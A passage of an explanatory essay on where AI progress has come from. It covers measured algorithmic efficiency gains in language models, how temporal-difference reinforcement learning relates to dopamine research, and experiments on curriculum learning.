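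The earlier systems in the table already used attention between the source sentence and the translation, so the comparison measures the saving from relying on attention alone, beyond whatever attention had saved in 2014. A FLOP count also leaves out the benefit of parallelism, which reduces training time without reducing the arithmetic. This may have mattered a great deal, since it made much larger training runs practical.

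### A decade of improvements in one number

Other researchers have tried to measure all design improvements together. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the computation required for image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months, but their estimate comes from retraining only six networks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a later estimate that the computation required for image recognition halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months.

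Progress in language models looks much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models, rather than retraining old ones, and attributed to better algorithms any improvement that growth in computation and data did not explain. According to Tadepalli, they estimated that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months would reduce it by a factor of a few hundred, and halving every 4.5 months by a factor of about a hundred million. Developers who had better algorithms also tended to have more computation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting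 for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which improvements account for the 22,000. They first took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. For each replacement, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain at a fixed loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

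| Modern choice | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the signals before each step | Rescale them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position markers | Sine and cosine markers | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified rescaling (RMSNorm) | Standard layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

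None of these changes alone doubles efficiency, and together they save less computing than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four of the changes at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying all the gains, including the one from switching architecture, predicts a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9.

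They think the reason is that the parts of a design depend on each other. A modern car with a Model T engine would probably run worse than the Model T did, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, multiplying the savings measured in separate ablations can give far too high a total for the value of human ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for improvements they did not test. They allowed a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some parts of a network process each word, about 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. These raise the total for small models only modestly, to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

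### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that the transformer's advantage depends on how much computation a developer uses. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, then subtracted from each model's loss the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss followed a power law for both designs, with a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

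Halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation with the transformer's exponent of 0.093, and about 31,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.067. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 when the target for the removable loss was lowered from 3.4 to 2.5. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, which suggests that the improvements since 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

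Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget on the extended curves, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the computing needed by a factor of 352. That is 72% of the total gain they could account for, measured in logarithms because the savings multiply.

Another 16% comes from dividing computation better between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, a 3.7-fold gain. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with 100 times the computation to make their models about 29 times larger and train them on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about tenfold. Later researchers traced the earlier advice to errors in the original experiments, such as relying on very small models. This part of the decade's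 algorithmic progress therefore corrected a mistake, and it would be odd to count it as search saved by insight.

A further factor of 2.6 for everything else brings the total to 3,360, or about three and a half orders of magnitude. This is within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data and many small unmeasured improvements could account for the difference.

The factor of 352 is an extrapolation. All the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, and training the largest took around 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold for another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total varied from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing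 the curves at any point, it varied from 17 to more than two million. The architecture switch and the better division of computation still accounted for most of the gain in every version.

Better settings might also improve the LSTM's curve, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and checked that adding a second layer did not help the LSTM, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search could narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale seems fairly secure, at least over the range they tested, but the estimate of its size in 2023 could easily be off by a factor of ten.

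If they are right, one good idea can look like continuous progress. A laboratory that used the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only increased its training budget would appear to make its algorithms 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. Much of the steady progress that forecasters attributed to new ideas may have come from the 2017 transformer saving more computing as training budgets grew. For training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 20, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, would have provided over the same time.

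### Did developers find what they were looking for?

The pattern could reflect researchers' habits more than the nature of learning algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, and illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose a model's capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training computation. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further to 20 changes nothing until *T* grows as well.

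They then suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. A company whose computing budget grows several-fold a year has little reason to look for methods that help only at a fixed budget, and companies with small budgets can't test methods that work only in large runs. If computation stopped growing, researchers might turn to using small runs better, as university groups already do to some extent. In that case, the history of the past decade would understate what insight can save on a fixed budget.

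Cunningham and colleagues suggest this possibility but do not test it. A figure they mention elsewhere gives it some support: better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is small by current standards and was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this reduction. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of only 1.33 for the modern transformer over the retro one. Part of the difference may arise because they measured FLOP rather than training time, which programmers can shorten by using a chip more fully without reducing the number of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also left data out of their experiments and included no innovations after 2023. Still, a factor of 700 makes it hard to believe that small-scale progress has been nearly exhausted since 2017.

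The research group Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs, both of which found that the gain grew with computation. One estimated a factor of 7 at a budget of 10^22 FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. The studies disagree badly about the size of the gain, but both estimates are well above the constant factor of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' total.

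Forethought also argues that if nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, a researcher who tried a clumsy version in 2026 would still have noticed that it was far better than an LSTM, because at that scale even a bad implementation might be a hundred times as efficient. Finding the idea in 2017 took more skill because the advantage was smaller and easier to miss. This is close to Kokotajlo's view that better engines made aircraft easier to design. Forethought's argument implies that growing computing budgets account for some of the progress that people credit to insight, and that an early insight saves only the computation developers would have wasted before someone else found the same thing. However, the argument relies on a hypothetical history, and someone still has to think of trying the design.

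### Compute and ideas since 2022

The studies so far mostly compare transformers with what came before them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked at 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, after the basic architecture had been settled. It used a statistical model to split differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into parts associated with training computation, release date and developer, and a remainder specific to each model.

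They attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to computation. The top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the top model at the beginning, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to using 7.5 times as much. Those improvements took about a year and a half, a rate of between threefold and fourfold a year, which is slightly faster than the long-run trend that Ho and colleagues had found.

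Ideas made more difference to small models. Among the major developers, the computation used to train the smallest model that reached a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also compared the efficiency of models from the same company, after allowing for their release dates. Models at the 90th percentile performed as well as those at the 10th would have with 41 times more computation. This spread is several times larger than the shared progress over the whole period, and some of it surely reflects how well each model's training suited the test.

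This is compatible with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms help large training runs most. Nearly all of the scale-dependent gain in their account comes from changes that developers had already made before October 2022, so it can't appear as progress in the later data. Mertens and colleagues also assumed that extra computation has the same effect for every model. If the transformer makes large amounts of computation more productive than an LSTM would, their method attributes the benefit to computation. The 80–90% share therefore doesn't mean that developers could have reached the same scores with the algorithms of 2012 and larger computers.

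The 50-fold figure may also overstate how much computing better ideas have saved. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the larger one.

### The forecast that expected slow progress

Cotra's biological anchors report, a prominent AI forecast, depended heavily on its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found a rate of about 200%, or a threefold gain each year. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 5, and 200% a year to a factor of about 730.

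Cotra based her estimate mainly on Hernandez and Brown. Their halving time of 16 months corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, but she chose a lower rate. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on the image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her forecasting model than on any other.

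Alexander thinks the error arose because matching AlexNet was an easy target, on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they demanded better performance. The 44-fold saving at AlexNet's level was therefore a poor guide to how much computing better designs would save at the frontier.

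Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close to what happened. Assuming the slower rate of algorithmic progress, she and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected the effective computation behind the largest models to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

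## Did reinforcement learning come from the study of dopamine, or the reverse?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the results were. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Nobody has to show it the correct action, so the method is useful for games and for controlling machines, where that action is often unknown.

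Some dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain of mammals behave much like one term in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This match is far closer than the one between a transformer's attention and a person's. AI researchers had the algorithm years before anyone noticed the match, so they did not take it from the study of these cells.

### From cats in boxes to a learning rule

The early ideas behind reinforcement learning came from psychologists who studied animals. Edward Thorndike watched cats work out how to escape from puzzle boxes. In 1911 he stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction followed it there before, and less likely if discomfort followed. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that would learn in a similar way.

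The law of effect does not specify how much an animal learns from each outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the answer to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats in the late 1960s. The rats first learned that one cue, such as a light, predicted an outcome. Kamin then presented a second cue, such as a tone, together with the first. The rats learned little about the tone, although the outcome followed it every time, because the light already predicted the outcome and there was no surprise to learn from.

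Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. On each trial, the strength of a cue changes in proportion to the outcome minus the total prediction from all the cues present. If the light already predicts 16 units of food and the animal gets 16, the difference is zero and the tone gains no strength. However, the model treats each trial as a single event, so it doesn't represent timing within the trial. It also can't explain why animals learn to respond to a cue that comes before another cue but never before the food itself.

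Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved both problems, though they started from a theory about neurons. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) recalls that he was hired in the late 1970s to assess an idea of Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force. Klopf thought that each neuron seeks a local equivalent of pleasure and avoids a local equivalent of pain. This conjecture led Barto and Sutton to the psychology of animal learning. Sutton developed rules in which learning depends on the difference between successive predictions, and in 1981 he and Barto published a model of conditioning based on them. In 1988 Sutton presented the method in general form as temporal-difference (TD) learning.

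### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

A TD learner stores a value *V* for each situation, or state, which is its estimate of the total reward still to come. When it goes from a state *s* to the next state *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

It then adds αδ to *V*(*s*), where α is the learning rate. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turn out better than expected and negative if they turn out worse. The term γ*V*(*s*′), which has no counterpart in Rescorla and Wagner's formula, lets the learner correct a prediction using its own next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome.

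Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets 16 units of juice. Let γ be 1 and α be one half, with all values starting at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the moment before the tone keeps a value of zero.

| Trial | Error at tone | Error at light | Error at juice | New value of tone | New value of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
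| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 15.5 |
| After many trials | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and half of the error goes into the value of the light. On the second trial, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 8. This rise is also an error, and half of it goes into the value of the tone. By the fifth trial, most of the error occurs at the tone. If the juice is withheld after many such trials, the error at the moment it was due is −16.

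Learning within a trial makes better use of experience than evolution does. An evolutionary program plays many games with one fixed strategy, counts the wins, and ignores everything that happened during play, whereas a TD learner can learn from every move. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon combined TD learning with a neural network and learned backgammon by playing against itself. After more than a million games, it played almost as well as the best human players.

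Backgammon has about 10^20 positions. Barto and his colleagues estimated that going through them once with dynamic programming, an exact method from control engineering, would have taken over 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the time. If a game has about 50 positions, TD-Gammon went through roughly 5×10^7 in a million games, which is 12 orders of magnitude fewer. The difference doesn't measure what TD learning saved, because nobody would have attempted the exact calculation. Barto credits much of the advantage to working only on positions that come up in play. This is called sampling, and physicists had used it long before.

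### Applying the algorithm to dopamine

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to press a lever for apple juice when a light came on. At first, many of the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light instead. When the experimenters added an earlier light that showed which of two levers would give juice, the neurons came to fire at that light. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, many of the neurons fired less than normal at about the time the juice usually came.

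In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski explained these results by proposing that dopamine signals the TD error. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued for this in a landmark paper the following year. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55% and 80% of the neurons recorded in those experiments fitted the pattern. Barto writes that he and his colleagues had developed the algorithms "in total absence of any knowledge" of how dopamine neurons behave.

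Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's procedure with rats, but used pulses of light to make genetically altered dopamine neurons fire when the expected reward arrived. With this stimulation, the rats learned about the added cue, as they should if a burst of dopamine acts as a prediction error.

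### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The same thing happened twenty years later. An ordinary TD learner estimates only the average reward, so it can't tell a certain reward of 6 from an even chance of 2 or 10. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bellemare, Dabney and Munos used mathematical results and record scores in Atari video games to argue that a program should learn the whole distribution of possible rewards. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), this helps partly because the network learns to distinguish situations with the same average reward but different risks.

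A later and simpler version, distributional TD, uses many predictors that give different weights to positive errors, when the reward is higher than predicted, and negative errors, when it is lower. Suppose the reward is 2 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 6. A predictor that learns three times as much from positive errors as from negative ones settles at 8, because an upward error of 2 with triple weight balances a downward error of 6. One with the opposite weighting settles at 4. If a reward of 6 then arrives, it produces a negative error in the optimistic predictor, at 8, and a positive error in the pessimistic one, at 4.

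Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the pattern of this AI algorithm in dopamine neurons. They used a Harvard laboratory's recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron they found the reversal point, the amount of water that left its firing rate unchanged. These points differed between neurons by more than random variation would explain (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*). Neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones also had higher reversal points, as the algorithm predicts. The team could reconstruct the distribution of rewards the mice had experienced by treating the firing rates as errors in a distributional TD model.

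The link between a neuron's weighting and its reversal point is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because neurons that differed only at random would not show it. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* notes that the results leave open where the unequal weighting comes from, and offers an explanation based on how neurons rescale reward signals.

### Challenges to the prediction-error theory

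Dudhabhate and Costa think the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to revise the theory substantially or abandon it. Costa has published some of the evidence against the standard version of the theory, so he has a stake in the dispute.

TD theorists can accommodate some awkward findings by adjusting their models. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should be no error. Samuel Gershman replied that small positive errors would occur all along the way if estimated value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Simple TD models also predict that when a reward comes early, firing will dip at the usual time, but the recordings show no dip. A model can avoid this false prediction by assuming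 that the reward ends the animal's wait. These adjustments are reasonable, but a theory that allows so many of them becomes hard to refute. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, also object that earlier versions give each stimulus its own fixed set of timing signals, which would be impractical for a brain that meets many stimuli.

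Learning without reward is harder to explain with the standard theory. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that triggered dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The standard theory predicts that the cues would gain value. They did not, but the rats did associate them with the events that followed. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, which were unrelated to reward at the time. One response is to keep the idea of prediction errors but apply it to more than reward. The brain would then still learn from surprise, but the signal would carry more information than the single number in Sutton's formula.

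Huijeong Jeong and colleagues rejected prediction errors altogether in 2022. In their model, ANCCR, an animal learns backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal works out which earlier events reliably come before rewards, and dopamine signals that an event is a likely cause. Jeong also worked on *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which tested this approach by changing how often mice heard a tone and then received sugar water.

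One group of mice waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials in a daily session of about an hour. The other waited 600 seconds and had six. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they began licking in anticipation, and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Intervals of 30 and 300 seconds gave a similar ratio, with 176 trials against 16.7. In an experiment with electric shocks, tripling the interval cut the number of trials needed to a third.

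In a standard TD model, more pairings in the same period should produce more learning. A defender of TD could make the learning rate α proportional to the time between rewards, but TD theory provides no reason to, while ANCCR predicts that relationship. This is strong evidence that the simple TD model is incomplete, but weaker evidence for ANCCR, since another theory might produce the same proportionality.

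Defenders of prediction errors also have evidence. Qian and colleagues trained animals to expect a reward after a cue, then gave them extra rewards. The animals' response to the cue weakened more if the extra rewards came without warning than if they followed a different cue. They argue that a learner that predicts forwards explains this better than one that looks back from each reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which supports ANCCR, replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar, so that rewards following one helped to preserve the response to the other. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* proposes a circuit that could calculate prediction errors.

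The outcome will show whether the brain evolved TD learning or a different algorithm that produces similar signals in simple tasks. It won't affect how well TD learning works in a computer.

### Experience replay and the hippocampus

People often trace another part of reinforcement learning, experience replay, to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories. A program with replay stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 in experiments with simulated agents that had to find food and avoid enemies. He argued that using an experience only once was wasteful, especially if it was rare or difficult to obtain.

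Neuroscientists also used work on artificial neural networks to explain how the brain stores memories. They had already suggested that the hippocampus passes memories to the cortex during sleep, and in 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly developed this into the theory of complementary learning systems. They started from the tendency of artificial networks to lose what they know when they train only on something new. If the cortex learns in a similar way, it needs to learn slowly and mix new experiences with old ones. The hippocampus could make this possible by storing new experiences quickly and replaying them over time.

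In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, which learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. It stored its last million experiences and trained on small random samples of them, a method called experience replay. Successive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order can push the network too far towards the current situation. They called replay "biologically inspired" and cited Lin and the complementary learning systems theory. They also tested the network without replay on five games to measure how much it contributed.

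| Game | Score with replay | Score without replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 10.2 | 31 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 141.9 | 7.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 | 2.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 | 2.9 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 373.2 | 2.9 |

Replay clearly mattered, but these ratios compare scores rather than computation, so they are not compute-equivalent gains. There are also other ways to avoid training on near-identical frames. A year later, many of the same researchers ran several copies of a program at once in different parts of a game and got better results without replay.

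The deep Q-network's replay only loosely resembles the brain's. The hippocampus often replays whole sequences in order and at high speed, while the network drew separate moments at random. Neuroscience may still have influenced the choice of method, since Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the paper, had done research on the hippocampus. But the method had been in the engineering literature for more than twenty years, so brain research could have saved DeepMind at most the work of deciding which old idea to try.

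### What a match with the brain shows

Birds and bats evolved wings independently, which biologists call convergence. If engineers and evolution arrive at the same algorithm independently, that is also convergence, and knowledge of the brain saved the engineers no search.

Distributional reinforcement learning passed fairly clearly from AI to neuroscience. Its inventors worked from mathematics and game scores, and the evidence from mice came afterwards. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say that finding it in the brain "validates" the method and suggests that AI research is on the right track. The finding may well encourage researchers to keep working on the method, but the Atari scores were already a better reason to do so. Neuroscientists also tend to look for the algorithms that AI has made prominent, so they are more likely to find matches with successful algorithms than with forgotten ones.

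Sutton and Barto knew nothing about the dopamine signal when they developed TD learning, but they did know how animals behave. Rescorla and Wagner had fitted their formula to animal experiments, and a formula that describes how rats learn is likely to resemble what happens in their brains. AI researchers therefore borrowed from evolution through the study of behaviour rather than of neurons.

Researchers could probably have developed temporal-difference (TD) learning without studying animal learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 adjusted its score for a position towards the score of a later one, which is the central idea of TD learning. Samuel apparently got the idea from a suggestion by Claude Shannon about chess, and didn't mention animals. Ian Witten published a TD rule in 1977 as part of a design for an automatic controller. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, from the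 1950s, relies on a similar step, and Barto found no sign that Bellman and Samuel knew of each other's work.

Psychology may still have saved time. Few AI researchers worked on trial-and-error learning in the 1960s and 1970s, and some who thought they did were instead training their programs on correct answers. Klopf's speculation persuaded Barto and Sutton to return to trial-and-error learning. Without them the field might have lost years, but it probably would not have had to test many more designs.

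If several people found nearly the same rule within a few decades, the rule can't be very hard to find, and the amount of computation evolution used to reach something similar is a poor estimate of how much is needed. But Samuel, Witten and Sutton all had human brains and some shared mathematics, so they were not independent in the way random trials are. Programs that automatically search for learning rules provide a stricter test.

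The TD learning rule is also only part of what evolution produced. It takes states and rewards as given, whereas an animal is born with senses that pick out useful features of the world and drives that make food, warmth and company rewarding. Developers have to supply the equivalents themselves, and Barto considers choosing the reward a critical difficulty in using reinforcement learning outside simulations.

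## Does teaching a machine in a child's order save training?

Animal trainers usually reward a rough attempt at a trick first, then only better ones, a method the psychologist B. F. Skinner called shaping. Schools likewise teach counting before algebra. In machine learning, a curriculum puts easy training examples before hard ones, whereas the normal practice is to shuffle them.

If training in the right order helps, a network should need fewer examples, with no change to its design or to the computation per example. That would make a curriculum unusually easy to borrow from psychology.

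### Starting small

Human childhood is long and dangerous. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, suggested that natural selection has not shortened it because immaturity helps children learn. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network has to retain "boys" across the clause "who chase dogs".

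The network failed to learn when Elman trained it on the full language from the start, even when he tried other starting weights and settings. He then divided the training into five stages of 10,000 sentences each. The first stage contained only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points at each later stage. This time the network learned the language and handled new sentences well.

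Elman saw a problem with the comparison to children, who hear complicated sentences from birth while their memory grows. So he gave a network the full language from the start but wiped its memory after every three or four words, then lengthened this window in stages until he stopped wiping the memory at all. The early stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final result was just as good. He thought that short fragments taught the network to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, which left far fewer wrong solutions it could settle on once it could process long sentences.

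He also knew of cases where starting small does harm because the easy examples lead the network to the wrong rule. Suppose a network must learn to answer yes when exactly one of two switches is on. If the trainer holds back the case with both switches on until late in training, the network usually learns to answer yes when at least one is on, and then can't correct itself.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce Elman's benefit from starting small and found the reverse. They used the same kind of network and nearly the same grammar, and tested six versions of the language. Some versions added rules of meaning, such as that only people could walk something and that the thing walked had to be a dog. For each version, they trained 20 networks on the full language and 20 in stages, with the same number of passes. Starting small did not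 improve results in any version, and it was especially harmful in the one closest to Elman's.

Different training settings could have explained why Rohde and Plaut's results disagreed with Elman's, so they repeated the experiment with settings close to his. Networks that started with the full language still had a lower error than those trained in stages, 0.088 against 0.107, but both did badly compared with networks trained with Rohde and Plaut's own settings, which had an error of only 0.0042. Changing the settings changed the error by a factor of about 20, while changing the order changed it by less than a fifth. This suggests that Elman's early networks failed because of how he had set up the training, but it doesn't explain why training in stages worked for him.

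Rohde and Plaut did find one clear benefit from starting small, but to get it they had to make every training sentence complex and remove all connection between a main clause and the clause inside it, even agreement in number. Real sentences are rarely like that, because the words in between usually carry some hint about the noun they describe, and a network can use these hints to learn long-range connections gradually. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they extended the negative result to networks with limited memory, finding that the memory limits hindered learning as the language became more like English.

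One proposed explanation is that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns before long-range ones whatever the order of the sentences. Enforcing the same progression in training therefore adds little, and may teach the network patterns it later has to unlearn.

### A definition that leaves out difficulty

Interest in the idea revived when Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave it a general form and a name. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability of drawing example *z* in ordinary training. At stage λ of a curriculum, which runs from 0 to 1, the trainer multiplies this by a weight between 0 and 1:

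*Q*_λ(*z*) ∝ *W*_λ(*z*) *P*(*z*)

No example's weight may fall as λ rises, and every weight must equal 1 at the end, so training finishes on the ordinary mixture of examples. The variety of the examples, measured as entropy, must also increase at every stage. If a trainer starts with three equally likely pictures and later adds seven more, with all ten equally likely, the entropy rises from 1.58 to 3.32 bits.

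These conditions don't define what makes an example easy. Adding pictures at random would also satisfy them, so an experiment that compares a curriculum only with ordinary training can't show that difficulty matters.

Bengio and colleagues drew on schooling and shaping, and cited Elman. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey images. The easy examples were squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks did best on varied shapes when they trained on the easy examples for the first half of the 256 allowed passes through the data. Because these networks were trained on more distinct images than the others, Bengio's team also trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did worse than the networks that started with the easy examples.

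They also trained a model to rank possible next words in text from Wikipedia. The model began with passages that used only the 5,000 most common words, and they added 5,000 more at each pass until it had 20,000. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank ended at 2.78, compared with 2.83 without a curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th instead of 17th. The gain was statistically significant but small.

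Bengio and colleagues thought that easy examples guide training towards a better solution by smoothing the problem, much as a blurred map shows the main valleys without the ditches. They considered this plausible but unproven, and expected some curricula to be useless.

### Easy first, hard first and random

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, included the comparison that the definition requires. They trained more than 25,000 networks on four collections of photographs. For each curriculum, they scored every picture for difficulty, enlarged the training set on a schedule, and added pictures in easy-first, hard-first or random order. The random order used the same schedule but ignored difficulty.

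The difficulty score was based on how reliably networks classified a picture correctly when they had been trained without it. This and several other measures of difficulty largely agreed. Under ordinary shuffled training, networks of similar design also learned the pictures in much the same order, starting with the easy ones. As in Rohde and Plaut's account, they did so without anyone arranging the pictures by difficulty.

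For the main test, they tried 180 schedules with each of the three orders on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 attempts will beat an average by luck alone. To allow for this, they also made 540 ordinary runs, sorted them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best group with the best schedule for each order. In this comparison, no order was significantly better than ordinary shuffling. On CIFAR-10, the highest average came from a random order.

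Easy-first training did help when time was short. A full run had 100 passes through the pictures. Easy-first training gave no benefit at 50 passes, a clear benefit at five, and a larger one at a single pass. At a single pass, the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a small set of pictures rather than from choosing easy ones.

Easy-first training also helped when labels were wrong, winning by a large margin after the team scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100. At two of the noise levels, however, the best schedules never reached the pictures with false labels. They worked by leaving out bad examples, which a developer could do without ordering the data.

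Both conditions apply to language models, which are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and much of that text is messy. Wu and colleagues saw this as a reason why curricula might suit large models, and cited two earlier language models, GPT-3 and T5, as examples of the practice. But they were referring to how the developers of both had mixed different sources of text in unequal proportions, which is a decision about which data to use and doesn't require putting the data in any order.

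### The amount of text a child meets

Children hear between two and seven million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Language models usually train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the text is transcribed speech and writing for children. If the order in which children learn explains part of their efficiency, the competition's results should show it.

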